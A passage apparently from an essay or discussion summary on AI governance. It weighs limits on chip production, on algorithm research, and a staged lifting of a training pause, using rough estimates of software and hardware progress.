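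Another commenter preferred to limit chip factories. If a large factory opens five years late, nobody can quickly make up the lost production, whereas delayed software can spread in a day. Developers could keep training on the chips they had, so they would use each software improvement as it arrived. But the limit would leave the existing 20 million H100-equivalents in place and reward anyone who found a way to do more with less. If software improved threefold each year, a system that started on 100,000 H100s would run on a gaming PC in about nine years if hardware also kept improving, and in nearly 13 years if it didn't. Freezing chips would therefore delay this by only three or four years.

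Limiting algorithm research would do more to prevent a small group from discovering a method like the one Byrnes expects. But this limit is much harder to enforce, since researchers can test ideas on a few chips. One commenter also thought that telling people not to study the human brain would backfire. If chip production continued, the limit would also recreate the situation that worried Sandberg, in which someone discovers the missing idea when hardware is already plentiful. MIRI's proposed agreement would avoid this by restricting chips, training and research together, but it would need far more political support than any single limit.

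Governments could also make the end of a pause less abrupt by raising the permitted size of training runs in stages. After a one-year pause in which hardware kept growing as before, the largest possible run would be about five times the old limit. If governments raised the limit fivefold every six months, developers would take another year to return to the old trend, and researchers would have six months to examine the models at each stage.
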